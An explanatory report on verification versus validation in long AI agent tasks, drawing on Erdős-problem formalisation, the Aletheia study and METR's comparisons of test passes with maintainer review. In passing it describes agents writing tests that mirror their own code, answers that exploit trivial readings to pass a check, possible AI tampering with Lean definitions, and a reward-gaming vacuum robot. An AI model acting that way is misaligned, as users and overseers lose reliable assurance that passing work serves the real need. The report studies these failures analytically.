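# Verification, validation and requirements errors in long AI tasks

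## What verification and validation mean

Verification checks a piece of work against its written specification. Validation checks whether the specification, and the work that follows it, serve the person who needs the result. Software and spacecraft engineers have distinguished between the two for decades. The distinction also applies to tasks given to AI agents, which are programs that work in many steps using tools such as databases or spreadsheets.

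Suppose a sales director asks an AI agent for a report on third-quarter sales. The agent collects every invoice from July through September, converts the foreign ones at the right exchange rates, adds them up correctly and draws charts that match the totals. But the company's fiscal year starts on 1 February, so its third quarter runs from August through October. The totals look plausible at a glance because two of the three months are right, but the director can't use them to compare the quarter with its sales target.

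### Boehm's two questions and the standards

The best-known short form of the distinction comes from the American software engineer Barry Boehm. He presented *Guidelines for verifying and validating software requirements and design specifications* at a European computing conference in 1979 and published a journal article, *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications*, in 1984. The textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* gives the 1984 wording as "am I building the product right?" for verification and "am I building the right product?" for validation. For the sales report, the answer to the first question is yes and the answer to the second is no. Both of Boehm's titles name requirements and design specifications as the things to check, so the questions apply to documents well before a finished program exists. Pezze and Young, in a textbook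 on software testing, likewise apply validation at two main points, the overall specification and the final code. At the specification, they look for discrepancies between what users need and what the analysts wrote down.

*Product Validation*, part of NASA's Systems Engineering Handbook, defines verification as objective evidence that the product met every "shall" statement in the requirements document. One such statement might be "The report shall cover the third quarter." Validation is done for customers and users, and it tests the product in the environment where it will be used, if possible by the people who will operate it. For example, to validate that a pilot can read the controls in low light, NASA suggests having a pilot perform flight tasks in a cockpit mock-up under those conditions.

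At NASA, a product goes through validation only after it has passed verification. If it fails validation, engineers first look for faults in the trial, such as untrained operators or uncalibrated equipment, and for anything that verification should have caught. If they rule those out, the design was not the right one for its users. NASA warns that systems that pass verification do fail in this way, and that such a failure can require extensive rework or even end the project.

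International standards make the same distinction. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), the current edition of standard 15288 on the life cycle of engineered systems, covers verification and validation in separate clauses, with a clause on transition between them. SEBoK's *Verification (glossary)* and SEBoK's *Validation (glossary)*, two entries in the online Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge, give the previous edition's definitions. Verification compares a system with its "required characteristics", and validation builds confidence that the system can achieve its intended use in the place where it will operate. IEEE (2024), the current edition of standard 1012, combines the two by requiring that the work conform to the requirements of the activity that produced it and satisfy its intended use and user needs.

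Usage is much less consistent than this suggests. SEBoK's *System Validation* defines validating a system as showing that it satisfies its system requirements "and/or" its stakeholder requirements, but under NASA's definition a check against system requirements is verification. IEEE's 2004 definition of validation has the same overlap, since it requires evidence both that software satisfies the system requirements and that it solves the right problem. The Latin roots don't settle the usage either. The US National Academies derive verification from *veritas*, truth, and validation from *valere*, to be worth. Radboud University's *Verification and validation* points out that checking whether physical reality conforms to a formula is a question about the formula's truth, so *veritas* would make it verification, yet computer scientists call it validation. The book *System Verification* reports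 that the variety of meanings confuses many system engineers.

Whichever names people use, someone has to check the work against the specification, and someone has to check both the specification and the work against the need. The rest of this report follows NASA's and Boehm's usage, which is more common.

### Requirements errors and execution errors

A *requirement* is something the finished work must do or be to serve its user, whether or not anyone wrote it down. The director needed August through October from the start, even though the request didn't mention those months. Many engineers use the word more narrowly. Jama Software, a company that sells tools for managing requirements, argues in *Validating Requirements* that people can validate only documented requirements, because an implicit one exists only in someone's mind. This makes sense as practical advice, since nobody can review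 an unwritten requirement, but the director's need for those months didn't depend on anyone documenting it.

A *specification* is the written form of the requirements. It can be a set of instructions, a suite of tests, a statement in mathematical notation or a scoring rule for the result. The director's one-line request is a specification, though not a detailed one.

Those two terms divide errors into two classes. An *execution error* is a failure to do what the specification says, such as skipping a week of invoices or applying last year's exchange rate. A *requirements error* is a specification that is wrong, incomplete or out of date, or a wrong guess that someone makes to fill a gap in it. The same output can contain either kind. If the director had written "fiscal third quarter, August through October" and the agent had still added up July through September, the same report would contain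 an execution error. Telling the two kinds apart requires reading the specification and knowing what the director wanted.

An *outcome check* tests the finished result against the specification without examining how the work was done. For the sales report, it might be a short script that adds up all invoices dated July through September and compares the sum with the total on the front page, a check that the agent's report passes.

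Requirements errors can exist only if written requirements can be wrong, which not everyone in software used to accept. *Software Requirements*, a 1976 paper by Bell and Thayer of the defence contractor TRW, described a school of thought in which requirements arise naturally and are correct by definition. On this view, programmers need no more than a bare requirement such as "do payroll", and if the customer describes every subroutine, they should build those subroutines without asking questions. Bell and Thayer thought the school was losing followers as the industry gained experience, because the resulting systems were often seriously deficient.

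Boehm taught a graduate class at the University of California, Los Angeles, and gave it a memo with a one-paragraph description of what was needed from a system for matching students to jobs. One team of students spent a month turning the paragraph into 48 pages of requirements, which several senior people at TRW judged better than most professional requirements documents. A second team then tried to design the system from those pages and recorded 32 separate problems. Boehm, who sat in on the meetings between the teams, put the true number above 50, or more than one per double-spaced page. The second team had recorded only the problems that got in the way of its design, and was not otherwise reviewing the requirements.

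### Missing, ambiguous, wrong and out of date

A specification can leave something out, allow two readings, state the wrong thing, or state something that used to be right.

A requirement is *missing* when the specification does not contain it. The director's request does not mention returned goods, so if the agent counts every invoice at full value, a product that half the customers sent back will look like a success. The completeness test in *Requirements Validation*, a San José State University checklist for students, is whether the document describes all important scenarios. In the 48 pages, Bell and Thayer found lists that ended in "etc." and functions that the system must perform "such as" the ones named. Such wording is an easy sign of trouble to spot, and it lets the customer demand functions that nobody had listed after the system exists. A task is an *underspecified task* when its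 instructions leave out information needed to do it as the user wants.

An *ambiguous* requirement is stated but has more than one reading, as "third quarter" does. San José State considers a document unambiguous if it defines exactly one system, and the director's request defines at least two reports. The memo to Boehm's class asked for "timely responses" to job queries, which one designer could take to mean seconds and another the next morning. Whoever does the work has to choose a reading, knowingly or not, and a wrong choice is a requirements error even though no sentence in the specification is false.

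A *wrong* requirement is clear but mistaken. The director, new to the company, writes "third quarter (July through September)" out of habit from a previous employer, though the new company's third quarter covers different months. The document would fail the checklist's test of correctness, which requires it to define the system the client needs. Requirements can also be wrong by being too specific. The students' document required the database to consist of three files, one each for students, employers and historical data. Bell and Thayer objected that separate files were only one of many designs that could hold those data.

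A requirement is *out of date* when it was right at the time of writing but the need has since changed. Perhaps the standing instructions say August through October, which was correct until a larger firm bought the company in spring and put it on the calendar year. In a chart of verification and validation questions, the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE, 2022) gives the question for the period after development as "Do we still have the right system?" Bell and Thayer also studied a large missile-defence system whose requirements had to change as the perceived threat changed and as the developers came to understand the actual needs better.

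These kinds overlap. "Third quarter" could be called a missing definition instead of an ambiguous phrase. When Bell and Thayer sorted the student designers' complaints a second time, they labelled three as contradictions between requirements. The students had filed all such cases under ambiguity, apparently because a contradiction leaves the document unclear on the point. It is more useful to separate errors by whether a careful worker could notice them from the specification alone. An agent that reads closely can sometimes see a gap or a double meaning and ask about it. A wrong or outdated date range looks clear, so the agent needs outside knowledge to doubt it.

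Wrong priorities fall under the same four kinds of error, because a priority is itself a requirement. It settles which other requirements give way when time or money runs short, or when they conflict. The introduction to ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 treats priorities this way, listing them with stakeholders' needs and constraints as things to define early in development. Jama Software likewise includes "prioritized" among the qualities of a good requirement statement. For example, the director may need the grand total by noon for a call with the board and not care about charts until Friday, but never say so. She may ask the agent to "concentrate on the big accounts" without saying whether big means revenue or growth. She may put precision first when a rough figure would do. Or she may have ranked the northern region first in January, before the company decided to close it. In each case the agent can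 meet every requirement on the list and still spend its effort on the wrong work.

### The distinction in AI safety, and the length of a task

AI safety adopted the distinction largely intact. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), which drew on a 2015 conference and whose text became the basis of an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures, lists verification ("Did I build the system right?") and validity ("Did I build the right system?") as separate research areas, alongside security and human control. It gives the form of a verification theorem about an AI agent: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the agent's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. An agent with such a proof can still behave badly if φ is false in the real world or ψ does not capture what people want. The paper's example of a bad ψ is a robot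 vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its container, it will repeatedly dump the same dirt and clean it up again. In the terms above, the robot makes no execution error, but the requirement is wrong because it should have been about the cleanliness of the floor. A false φ is also an error in the specification if one counts the assumptions as part of it. That seems reasonable, because a director may well believe without checking that "all sales appear in the invoice database".

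People now give AI agents much larger jobs than the vacuum cleaner's one instruction in one room. The size of a job is usually measured by its *task length*, the time a skilled human would need to do it. A sales report that takes an analyst an afternoon has a task length of one afternoon, even if an agent delivers it in four minutes. The measure depends somewhat on which human does the task, since an outside analyst would first have to find out how the company counts its quarters, while a colleague of ten years would already know. A long task can also require almost no decisions, such as copying ten thousand addresses by hand.

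Still, many longer jobs seem to leave more to decide. Suppose the director asks for a system that will produce the report every quarter for the next five years, which might take a skilled developer several months. Someone has to decide who may see the figures, how to treat a customer that changes region and what should happen when the fiscal year changes, and the director may not have thought about any of this. The longer job also contains far more code, with more places for ordinary mistakes, so it is not obvious whether those mistakes or requirements errors grow faster. As AI tasks get longer, do requirements and priorities account for a larger share of the errors made, the errors left after checking or the human time spent?

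## Why a check against a specification cannot show that the specification is wrong

Which errors a check catches depends on what it compares. An outcome check's only information about the user's need is what someone wrote down, so it can catch execution errors but will pass a result that faithfully follows a mistaken request.

### The four cases

Suppose someone turns the sales director's request into a fuller specification, which requires the front page to give total sales for July through September and the charts to agree with that total. The director needs August through October. Let S be the set of reports that meet the specification and N the set the director would accept. Checking the finished report against the specification can only establish whether the report belongs to S.

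| Report | In S? | In N? | Check | Does the check match her need? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives both periods, clearly labelled | yes | yes | pass | yes |
| Gives July–September only | yes | no | pass | no |
| Gives August–October only | no | yes | fail | no |
| Gives July–September with a week missing | no | no | fail | yes |

If an agent looks up the fiscal calendar and delivers a report for August through October, the report fails the check. Someone will probably ask why, and may well discover the mistake in the specification. A report for only July through September passes, so nobody has a reason to ask. The same problem occurs in software when AI-written code passes its tests but reviewers reject it.

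In the last row, the check correctly fails the report, but the repair doesn't help the director. Once the agent adds the missing week, the report belongs in the second row, because it passes the check but she still can't use it.

A natural response is to check more thoroughly. Real checks usually cover only part of a specification. A script that compares totals never looks at the charts, so it also accepts reports with wrong charts. Let T be the set of reports that pass the actual check. T contains all of S plus some reports outside S. The reports that pass although the director would reject them then fall into two groups:

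T \ N = ((T \ S) \ N) ∪ (S \ N)

The backslash means "without", so T \ N is everything in T that is not in N. The first group contains reports that violate the specification in ways the script misses. Every added test can shrink this group, and a perfect check, for which T equals S, empties it. The second group contains reports that follow the specification but don't serve the director. These reports are all in S, so a check against the specification would be wrong to reject any of them. Better checking therefore reduces the number of execution errors that survive but doesn't change the number of surviving requirements errors, which then make up a larger share of the total.

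The results of a check can still hint that the specification is wrong. If every attempt fails, the specification may be impossible to satisfy. If the first attempt at a supposedly hard task passes, the specification may require too little. But in both cases the suspicion comes from a person's expectation of how hard the task should be, which is not part of the check.

### When an agent writes its own tests

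Coding agents often write the tests as well as the code. Suppose the director's agent reads "third quarter" as July through September and writes a database query for those months. It then writes tests to check that the total equals the sum of all invoices from 1 July to 30 September and that an invoice from 1 October is not counted. These tests are useful because they will fail if a later change to the code drops a week of invoices. But the query and the tests rely on the same reading of "third quarter", so they would agree about the dates even if that reading were wrong. More tests written from that reading would not reveal the error.

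SE-ML's *Verification-First Engineering*, a guide to working with coding agents, uses the term "sycophantic testing" for a related habit, in which agents write tests that match the code they have just produced instead of the requirements. The resulting suite can have high coverage but little value for validation. The guide recommends writing tests before asking the agent for code. This stops the tests from copying the code, but an agent that has misunderstood "third quarter" will still build that misunderstanding into its tests. To catch the error, the tests have to come from someone who reads the request separately and knows something the agent doesn't. A second agent given the same one-line request would quite possibly make the same guess.

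SE-ML also describes misreadings that come early in a large job. The agent builds a whole feature on the misreading, and people notice only after several rounds of changes, when the design is hard to undo. This is practical advice, without figures for how often it happens. A study of mathematical problems, described below, gives figures for an agent that checked its own answers.

### What a proof assistant checks

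Better tests would not fully solve this problem, because it remains even when the check is almost perfect, as in formal mathematics. A proof assistant, such as the widely used Lean, is a program in which people or AI systems write mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language. Lean's core, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and the rules of logic and the last step yields exactly the statement being proved, so nobody has to trust the proof's author.

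*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection, begun at Google DeepMind, of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, of which 1,642 are open research problems. A solution counts if Lean's kernel accepts it with no axioms beyond the three standard ones. The kernel is fallible, and its developers have fixed at least one exploitable bug. An AI system could also try to tamper with the surrounding definitions, so the project runs separate tools to guard against that. Still, T and S are about as close here as they get anywhere.

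The kernel can't judge whether a statement says what was intended. For example, if someone asks for the value of 1/2 × 2 and leaves a blank for the answer, Lean by default chooses the kind of number only after processing both sides of the equation. The equation holds if the blank contains the rational number 1. It also holds if the blank contains the whole number 0, because Lean rounds whole-number division down and 1/2 becomes 0. Both answers therefore have valid proofs. The project's maintainers now specify the kind of number before anyone fills in the blank.

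### Erdős Problem 728

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, has collected on the website ErdosProblems.com since 2023. Problem 728 comes from a paper Erdős wrote with three colleagues. For whole numbers a, b and n, call a + b − n the gap. The problem is to find how large the gap can be if a!·b! divides n!·(gap)!, where n! (n factorial) is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n. In the website's version, a and b must both exceed εn, where ε is some positive number, and the question is whether the gap can exceed C·log n for any constant C.

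Read literally, the question is trivial. If a and b both equal n, the gap is also n and both products are n!·n!, so one divides the other. Since n grows much faster than log n, a large enough n works for any C. This solution holds for every ε below 1, and for larger values the team for AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, pointed out a similar family of solutions with very large a and b. *Open-access mathematical research insights*, a site that reproduces the website's entry, also records attempts to work out what the question should have been. The four mathematicians presumably meant a and b to be at most n, but a = b = n meets that condition too, so they probably had in mind something stricter, such as a and b at most (1 − ε)n.

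*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes an AI solution that arrived before anyone had settled which version of the problem was intended. On 4 January 2026 Kevin Barreto announced a proof in Lean. He had obtained an informal argument from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and passed it to Aristotle, Harmonic's system for producing formal proofs. The proof resolved one version of the problem, and after discussion, participants in the website's forum agreed to regard it as a partial result. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument would extend to the version the forum had identified, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a formal proof of that version. Both proofs were formal, and people decided that only the second solved the problem after discussing what Erdős had meant.

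The mathematician Terence Tao accordingly described the problem as solved in its spirit, as the website's community had reconstructed it. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) lists the result as an answer to a strengthened formulation of an ambiguous original. People repaired the statement in different ways. The forum's condition keeps a and b well below n. The corrected Lean statement on Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728* page instead requires ε to be small and limits the gap so that it stays proportional to log n. The theorem that Sothanaphan writes up satisfies both, with a and b close to n/2, so the difference did no harm here.

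### Where wrong formal statements come from

*Formal Conjectures* has fixed 291 statements that failed to capture the intended mathematics and sorts them by where the mistake arose.

| Origin | Type of error | Cases fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into Lean | Syntactic | 9 (3%) | Brackets in the wrong place |
| Translation into Lean | Semantic | 103 (35%) | "All coefficients are odd" also covered the endless zeros above a polynomial's highest power |
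| Translation into Lean | Misrepresentation | 140 (48%) | The translator left out a condition, which made the statement false |
| Source leaves something unsaid | Implicit convention | 23 (8%) | The source meant "for all large enough N" |
| Source is wrong | Reporting | 15 (5%) | A 1969 paper omitted "at most", which a 1968 paper had included |
| Source is wrong | Mathematical | 1 (0.3%) | Problem 728 |

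Translation accounts for 252 of the 291, or 87%. Whether those are execution errors or requirements errors depends on whose work is being judged. The translator had an accurate text and failed to follow it, which is an execution error. An AI system that then receives the Lean statement has a wrong specification, and even a flawless proof of it is no use. The same thing can happen inside one long task. An agent that misstates a requirement in its own plan makes an execution error, and everything it later builds from that plan carries a requirements error. Anyone counting the two kinds of error has to decide first whose work they are judging.

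The percentages cover only errors that people found, so they probably overrepresent the easy ones. A reviewer who knows Lean can spot a translation error by comparing the Lean statement with its source. Spotting an error in the source itself requires knowledge of the field, and *Formal Conjectures* ranks source errors as the hardest for a Lean expert without that knowledge to fix. The 5% figure for source errors is therefore likely too low.

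Review also missed some errors, even though a reviewer who knows both Lean and the relevant mathematics checks every contribution and AI tools compare the statements with their sources. An audit of 100 statements, sampled at random from those that are not open problems, found 14 that were unfaithful to their sources, a count the project treats as a minimum. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were still valid problems, no easier than the originals. Four were impossible to prove as written, so a correct proof of the intended claim could never pass. The other three required less than their sources did, so a proof could pass without establishing what mathematicians wanted to know.

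The project uses provers to look for faulty statements. AlphaProof regularly tries to prove and disprove every statement in the collection, and when it succeeds on an open problem, a person inspects the result. Most of these successes expose a faulty statement. The kernel accepts the proof whether or not the statement is faulty, so it takes a person to recognize that the problem shouldn't have been that easy.

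Other collections have similar trouble. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, dropped Vaught's conjecture from its candidates because the formal version followed trivially from the continuum hypothesis. Vaught's conjecture, from logic, says that a particular kind of infinite quantity cannot lie strictly between the number of whole numbers and the number of real numbers. The continuum hypothesis says that no infinity lies between them at all.

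### Seven hundred open conjectures

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, measured how often an AI system solves the wrong problem correctly. In December 2025 they ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. The agent's verifier, which reads answers in ordinary mathematical language, judged 212 of them potentially correct, and human mathematicians then graded those.

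The graders reached a firm verdict on 200 solutions. They found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had intended. The other 50 relied on an interpretation that missed his intent, often one that made the problem trivial.

Misdirected answers made up 27% of the 187 failures, and all of the failures that remained once the graders had set the flawed answers aside. A perfect check of mathematical correctness would have raised the share of useful answers from 6.5% of the 200 to 21% of the 63. Raising it further required someone to work out what Erdős had been asking.

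The 27% is not a general rate. Aletheia's verifier had already discarded 488 answers, many of them presumably flawed, so execution errors made up a larger share of the original total. Some of the flawed answers may also have misread their problems, since the graders had no need to check for this once the mathematics failed. The choice of problems also favoured misdirected answers, because these problems had stayed open and an agent searching for something it could prove was more likely to succeed where the wording accidentally allowed an easy answer. Tasks like writing a sales report are not selected in this way, but any agent that works hard to pass a check, on a task whose real goal is difficult, has some reason to end up in the part of S outside N.

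Most of the 50 came from a missing requirement. Bloom's site explains which conventions its problems follow, but the team had not given Aletheia that explanation. For example, the agent confused two standard operations on sequences that are both called "convolution". Aletheia's own verifier lacked the same conventions and had passed all 50. This is the closest thing here to a measurement of an agent checking its own misreading, though it covers only one system and an unusual kind of task.

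A smaller number came from errors in the problems themselves, in some cases from slips on the website or in Erdős's own papers. Problem 75 is about graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. It asks for a graph that needs uncountably many colours if no two linked points may share one, but in which every finite part contains a large group of points with no links between them. Aletheia found a correct and non-trivial solution. Outside experts explained that the number of points should also have been limited to the smallest uncountable infinity. The website had copied the problem accurately from a 1995 paper, in which Erdős himself had left out this condition. Even a worker who followed the original text exactly would have solved the wrong problem, and a checker who compared the result with that text would have missed the error.

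Feng and colleagues describe the last stage as the longest and most arduous. They had to find out whether each solution already existed in the literature and whether it addressed the intended problem, and they point out that formal verification could not have helped with either difficulty. They don't separate the time spent on the two, and elsewhere they name the literature search as the harder part, so we can't tell how many hours went into interpretation. The literature search also kept changing the results. At one stage they counted nine new solutions, but the revised paper of February 2026 counts four. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, still reports five.

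### Can a specification be complete enough?

All of these cases involve a defective specification, so one might object that they only show the need to write S carefully enough that it matches N. If S equals N, the second and third rows of the table are indeed empty, and passing the check means that the user has what she needs.

For some tasks, a specification can cover nearly everything the user wants. If a user wants a list of numbers in ascending order, the output must contain the same numbers as the input, each as often as before, and none may be smaller than the one before it. Apart from running time and memory, there is hardly anything else to specify. But if the list contains customers sorted by revenue, the user may also care about the order of customers with equal revenue, and then the specification is incomplete.

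It also nearly holds for famous mathematical problems, where many people have examined one statement for years. *Formal Conjectures* reports that its existing statements served as trusted targets for several major results announced in 2026, including a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem about polynomials. OpenAI used the project's Lean statement for its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, changing only technical matters such as notation. The Clay Mathematics Institute has published an official description of the Millennium Prize Problem about these equations. The statements were trustworthy because other people wrote and reviewed them before the solver had a solution to defend.

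A user who mainly wants to avoid bad results doesn't need S to equal N. It is enough that S lies inside N, so that everything that passes is acceptable, even if the check also rejects some good work. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), another set of problems from Bloom's site, does something like this. When a problem allowed several readings, it used the one that seemed to best capture the spirit of the question, which was usually, though not always, the hardest. This approach has limits, because readings can't always be ranked from easy to hard. Problem 741 depends on the "density" of a set, the share of all whole numbers that belong to it. For some sets this share never settles as one counts higher, so mathematicians also use an upper and a lower density, roughly the highest and lowest levels to which the share keeps returning. An AI agent disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for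 upper density, and the question is still open for lower density, so no single reading can stand in for the others.

Writing a precise specification does expose gaps. Several attempts to put Erdős Problem 978 into Lean showed that its one-sentence question needed three further conditions, and the website now includes them. This is the best argument for the objection, and it explains why researchers are interested in methods that turn a user's intent into a formal specification. But someone still had to recognise that the original wording allowed cases nobody cared about, and that is validation. Formalising the question makes the comparison between S and N happen earlier, but the comparison is still needed because no check against S can establish that S equals N.

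Mathematics is also a favourable case. Most of these statements run to a few lines, the reviewers are experts, and what Erdős wanted to know in 1975 has not changed. Even so, 14 statements out of 100 were unfaithful. A specification for the director's reporting system would run to many pages, and its reviewers would each know only part of the business. Even if it matched her needs on the day she approved it, it would stop matching them when the company changed its fiscal year.

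## AI code that passes its tests and is rejected by reviewers

Software shows this problem more clearly than mathematics does, because programmers routinely check the same work in two ways. In an open-source project, anyone may propose a change to the code, called a pull request. Automated tests run on it first, as an outcome check. Then a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, reads the change and decides whether to merge it into the project. If the maintainer rejects a change that passed the tests, the tests have missed something, which could be an ordinary bug or a requirement that nobody wrote down.

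### Fifteen changes, none ready to merge

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared the two checks in its August 2025 *Research Update*. The update covers 18 tasks from two projects, the JavaScript library stdlib-js and the Python testing tool hypothesis. The projects' developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, 1.3 hours on average. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks without seeing the tests, which came from the developers' solutions. It passed all the tests in 38% of its attempts, give or take 19 percentage points.

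METR's researchers then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks and looked for five kinds of problem. None of the 15 changes was ready to merge, although four had passed every test. The last column of the table below compares each problem with the general instructions the agent received for every task.

| Problem | Among 4 that passed the tests | Among 11 that failed | Did the general instructions cover it? |
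|---|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 1 | 11 | Yes: solve the issue |
| Too few tests for the new code | 4 | 10 | Partly: test the solution and include the scripts |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 3 | 8 of 9 | No |
| Formatting or typing errors | 3 | 8 | Yes: run the project's own checks |
| Other quality problems, such as long-winded code | 2 | 7 | No |

Where the project had automatic checks, METR had told the agent to run them, so formatting errors there are execution errors. Nobody had told the agent to write documentation. But both projects are public and well documented, and METR read all 18 task descriptions and judged that an agent could solve the tasks without private knowledge. Missing documentation is therefore an execution error if the specification includes the project's written rules and the conventions visible in its existing code, as well as the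 text the agent received. Otherwise, it is a requirements error.

Task descriptions sometimes leave requirements unclear or unstated. One stdlib-js task asked for a function that runs a given piece of code once for each item in a list. The agent's version also returned the list, while the human developer's version returned nothing. METR's reviewer could not tell from the instructions which was right, and the tests didn't cover the difference. In a hypothesis task, the agent's code ignored a case in which users had registered their own settings for a type. The task description doesn't mention that case, but a careful reader might have inferred it from a maintainer's comment underneath, which says to treat the new feature "in much the same way" as an existing one.

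METR also estimated how long a person would need to repair the changes. The average was 42 minutes for all 15 and 26 minutes for the four that had passed the tests. The latter is about a third of the time it took to do such tasks from scratch. METR calls these estimates very rough, and the original developers did not make them. But the estimates measure human time, while the other figures count errors. Each of the 15 changes had at least three of the five problems, so even quick repairs added up.

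### Four maintainers and 296 changes

In March 2026 METR published a larger study, in which two maintainers of scikit-learn, one of Sphinx and one of pytest reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark has 500 tasks from 12 Python projects. Each task gives an agent the description of a problem that a project has since fixed, and the agent succeeds if its code passes the tests from the human fix. The reviewed changes came from five models, from the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the main comparison METR sent the maintainers only changes that had passed the tests and counted all others as rejected. It did not tell the maintainers which changes came from an AI.

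Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by this baseline, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted acceptance rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rates, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Even with it, maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

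The maintainers rejected almost a third of the human changes that their own projects had accepted, yet on average they rated the human changes 90% of the way to being mergeable. Many of the rejections must have been over small matters on which maintainers differ. What counts as acceptable therefore varies somewhat with the reviewer, and it also varies by project. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest, though the pytest figure depends on a single reviewer.

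METR made the review somewhat easier for the agents by asking maintainers to overlook missing tests. But it also made the review harder by giving each agent only one attempt, while a human contributor would normally revise the change after hearing the objections. METR does not conclude that the models are incapable of meeting a maintainer's standards, and it thinks better prompting could resolve many of the remaining complaints. If so, some of the complaints concern things the agents would have done if asked.

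### Sorting the reasons for rejection

The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection, and METR's three named categories seem at first to separate execution errors from unstated requirements.

| Main reason | An execution error if | A requirements error if |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality: the change doesn't fix the problem, or has bugs | the description was clear and the code doesn't do what it says | the description allowed two readings and the agent chose the wrong one |
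| Breaks other code | the change breaks behaviour that the project documents or tests | it breaks something users rely on but nobody wrote down |
| Code quality: long-winded code, or code that ignores the project's standards | the project has a written style guide that covers the point | the standard exists only as a habit among the maintainers |

Most core functionality complaints are probably execution errors that the tests were not thorough enough to catch, and much of what maintainers call code quality is house style that no task description mentions. But every category can contain both execution errors and unstated requirements, and METR did not record which standards the projects had written down. METR also has a fourth category for rejections without a documented reason.

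In everyday projects, reviewers can reject an agent's code for reasons unrelated to the code itself. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports on 717 agent-written pull requests that researchers inspected by hand. It separates rejections due to the agent's own failures from those due to the project's workflow and those that nobody explained, and it warns that merge rates don't distinguish among the three.

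So the 24-point gap is an upper limit on the requirements errors that passed the tests and that a maintainer then noticed. It includes bugs that the tests missed, requirements that nobody stated, and any difference in taste that the 68% baseline fails to remove. Requirements errors could account for most of the gap or for a small part of it. A maintainer who shares the agent's wrong idea of what users need will accept the change, and METR's figures can't show how often that happens.

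From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the share of changes that maintainers accepted hardly rose, but many attempts that would earlier have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. This would be expected if better models make fewer execution errors but still make other errors that reviewers catch. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, the improvement was mainly in code quality. GPT-5 was considerably weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models.

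### What changes when someone states the requirement

A cleaner way to separate the two kinds of error is to give an agent the same task twice, once with the requirement in writing and once without it. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang et al., 2026) did this with requirements that reviewers had raised in real projects. In one case, a contributor to Pydantic, a Python library for checking data, added a feature by changing a public data format. The reviewer pointed out that this would break other people's code and suggested adding a parameter instead.

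He and colleagues used language models to turn such comments into 303 repair tasks in 75 Python projects, and people inspected every task they kept. Each task has a planted bug, one set of tests that checks the repair and another that checks the reviewer's requirement. The table gives the share of repairs that fixed the bug but violated the requirement.

| Model | Requirement not stated | Requirement stated |
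|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 49.3% | 35.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79.2% | 53.6% |

Violations in the first column are by definition requirements errors and those in the second are execution errors, but the agents would have made many of the first kind even if they had been told the requirement. Stating it lowered GPT-5.5's violation rate by 16 points, or about a third, and the other models' rates by between 22% and 32%. On tasks like these, counting every breach of an unstated rule as a requirements error therefore overestimates how much better instructions would help. In the first column, GPT-5.5 also met the requirement more than half of the time without being told, either because it worked out what the project wanted or because its natural solution happened to comply.

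All four models fixed fewer of the planted bugs when the requirement was stated, from 0.7 points fewer for GPT-5.5 to 9.9 points fewer for GPT-5.4-mini. He and colleagues suggest that the added requirement may have steered agents away from simpler repairs. But each model had only one attempt per task in each condition, so some of the difference could be chance.

These rates don't apply to METR's gap. He and colleagues kept only tasks in which a plausible repair could violate the requirement, so violations are common by design. They also dropped review comments about formatting, naming and documentation, because they wanted requirements that a test could check. That excludes much of what METR's reviewers complained about, and agents might follow a stated formatting rule more reliably than one about error handling.

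### Seventeen lines and five hundred

In METR's first study, reviewers accepted none of the four changes that had passed the tests. In the second, they accepted about half, after the adjustment. The human solutions changed over 500 lines on average in the first study and about 17 in the second. The gap between passing tests and being accepted therefore seems to grow with the size of the task. This may be because a larger change touches more of a project's conventions, and a single violation is enough for reviewers to reject it.

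METR says that the two studies are not strictly comparable and notes that the first used much harder tasks. In the first study, METR's own staff reviewed the changes, knowing that an AI had written them, and there was no human baseline to adjust for. That study used one model, which was older than most of those in the second. It also counted missing tests against the agent, while the maintainers in the second study had instructions to ignore them. Ignoring missing tests would not have made the four changes acceptable, because each had at least two other problems. But four is a very small sample. Even if reviewers accepted half of all such changes, they would reject four in a row about one time in 16.

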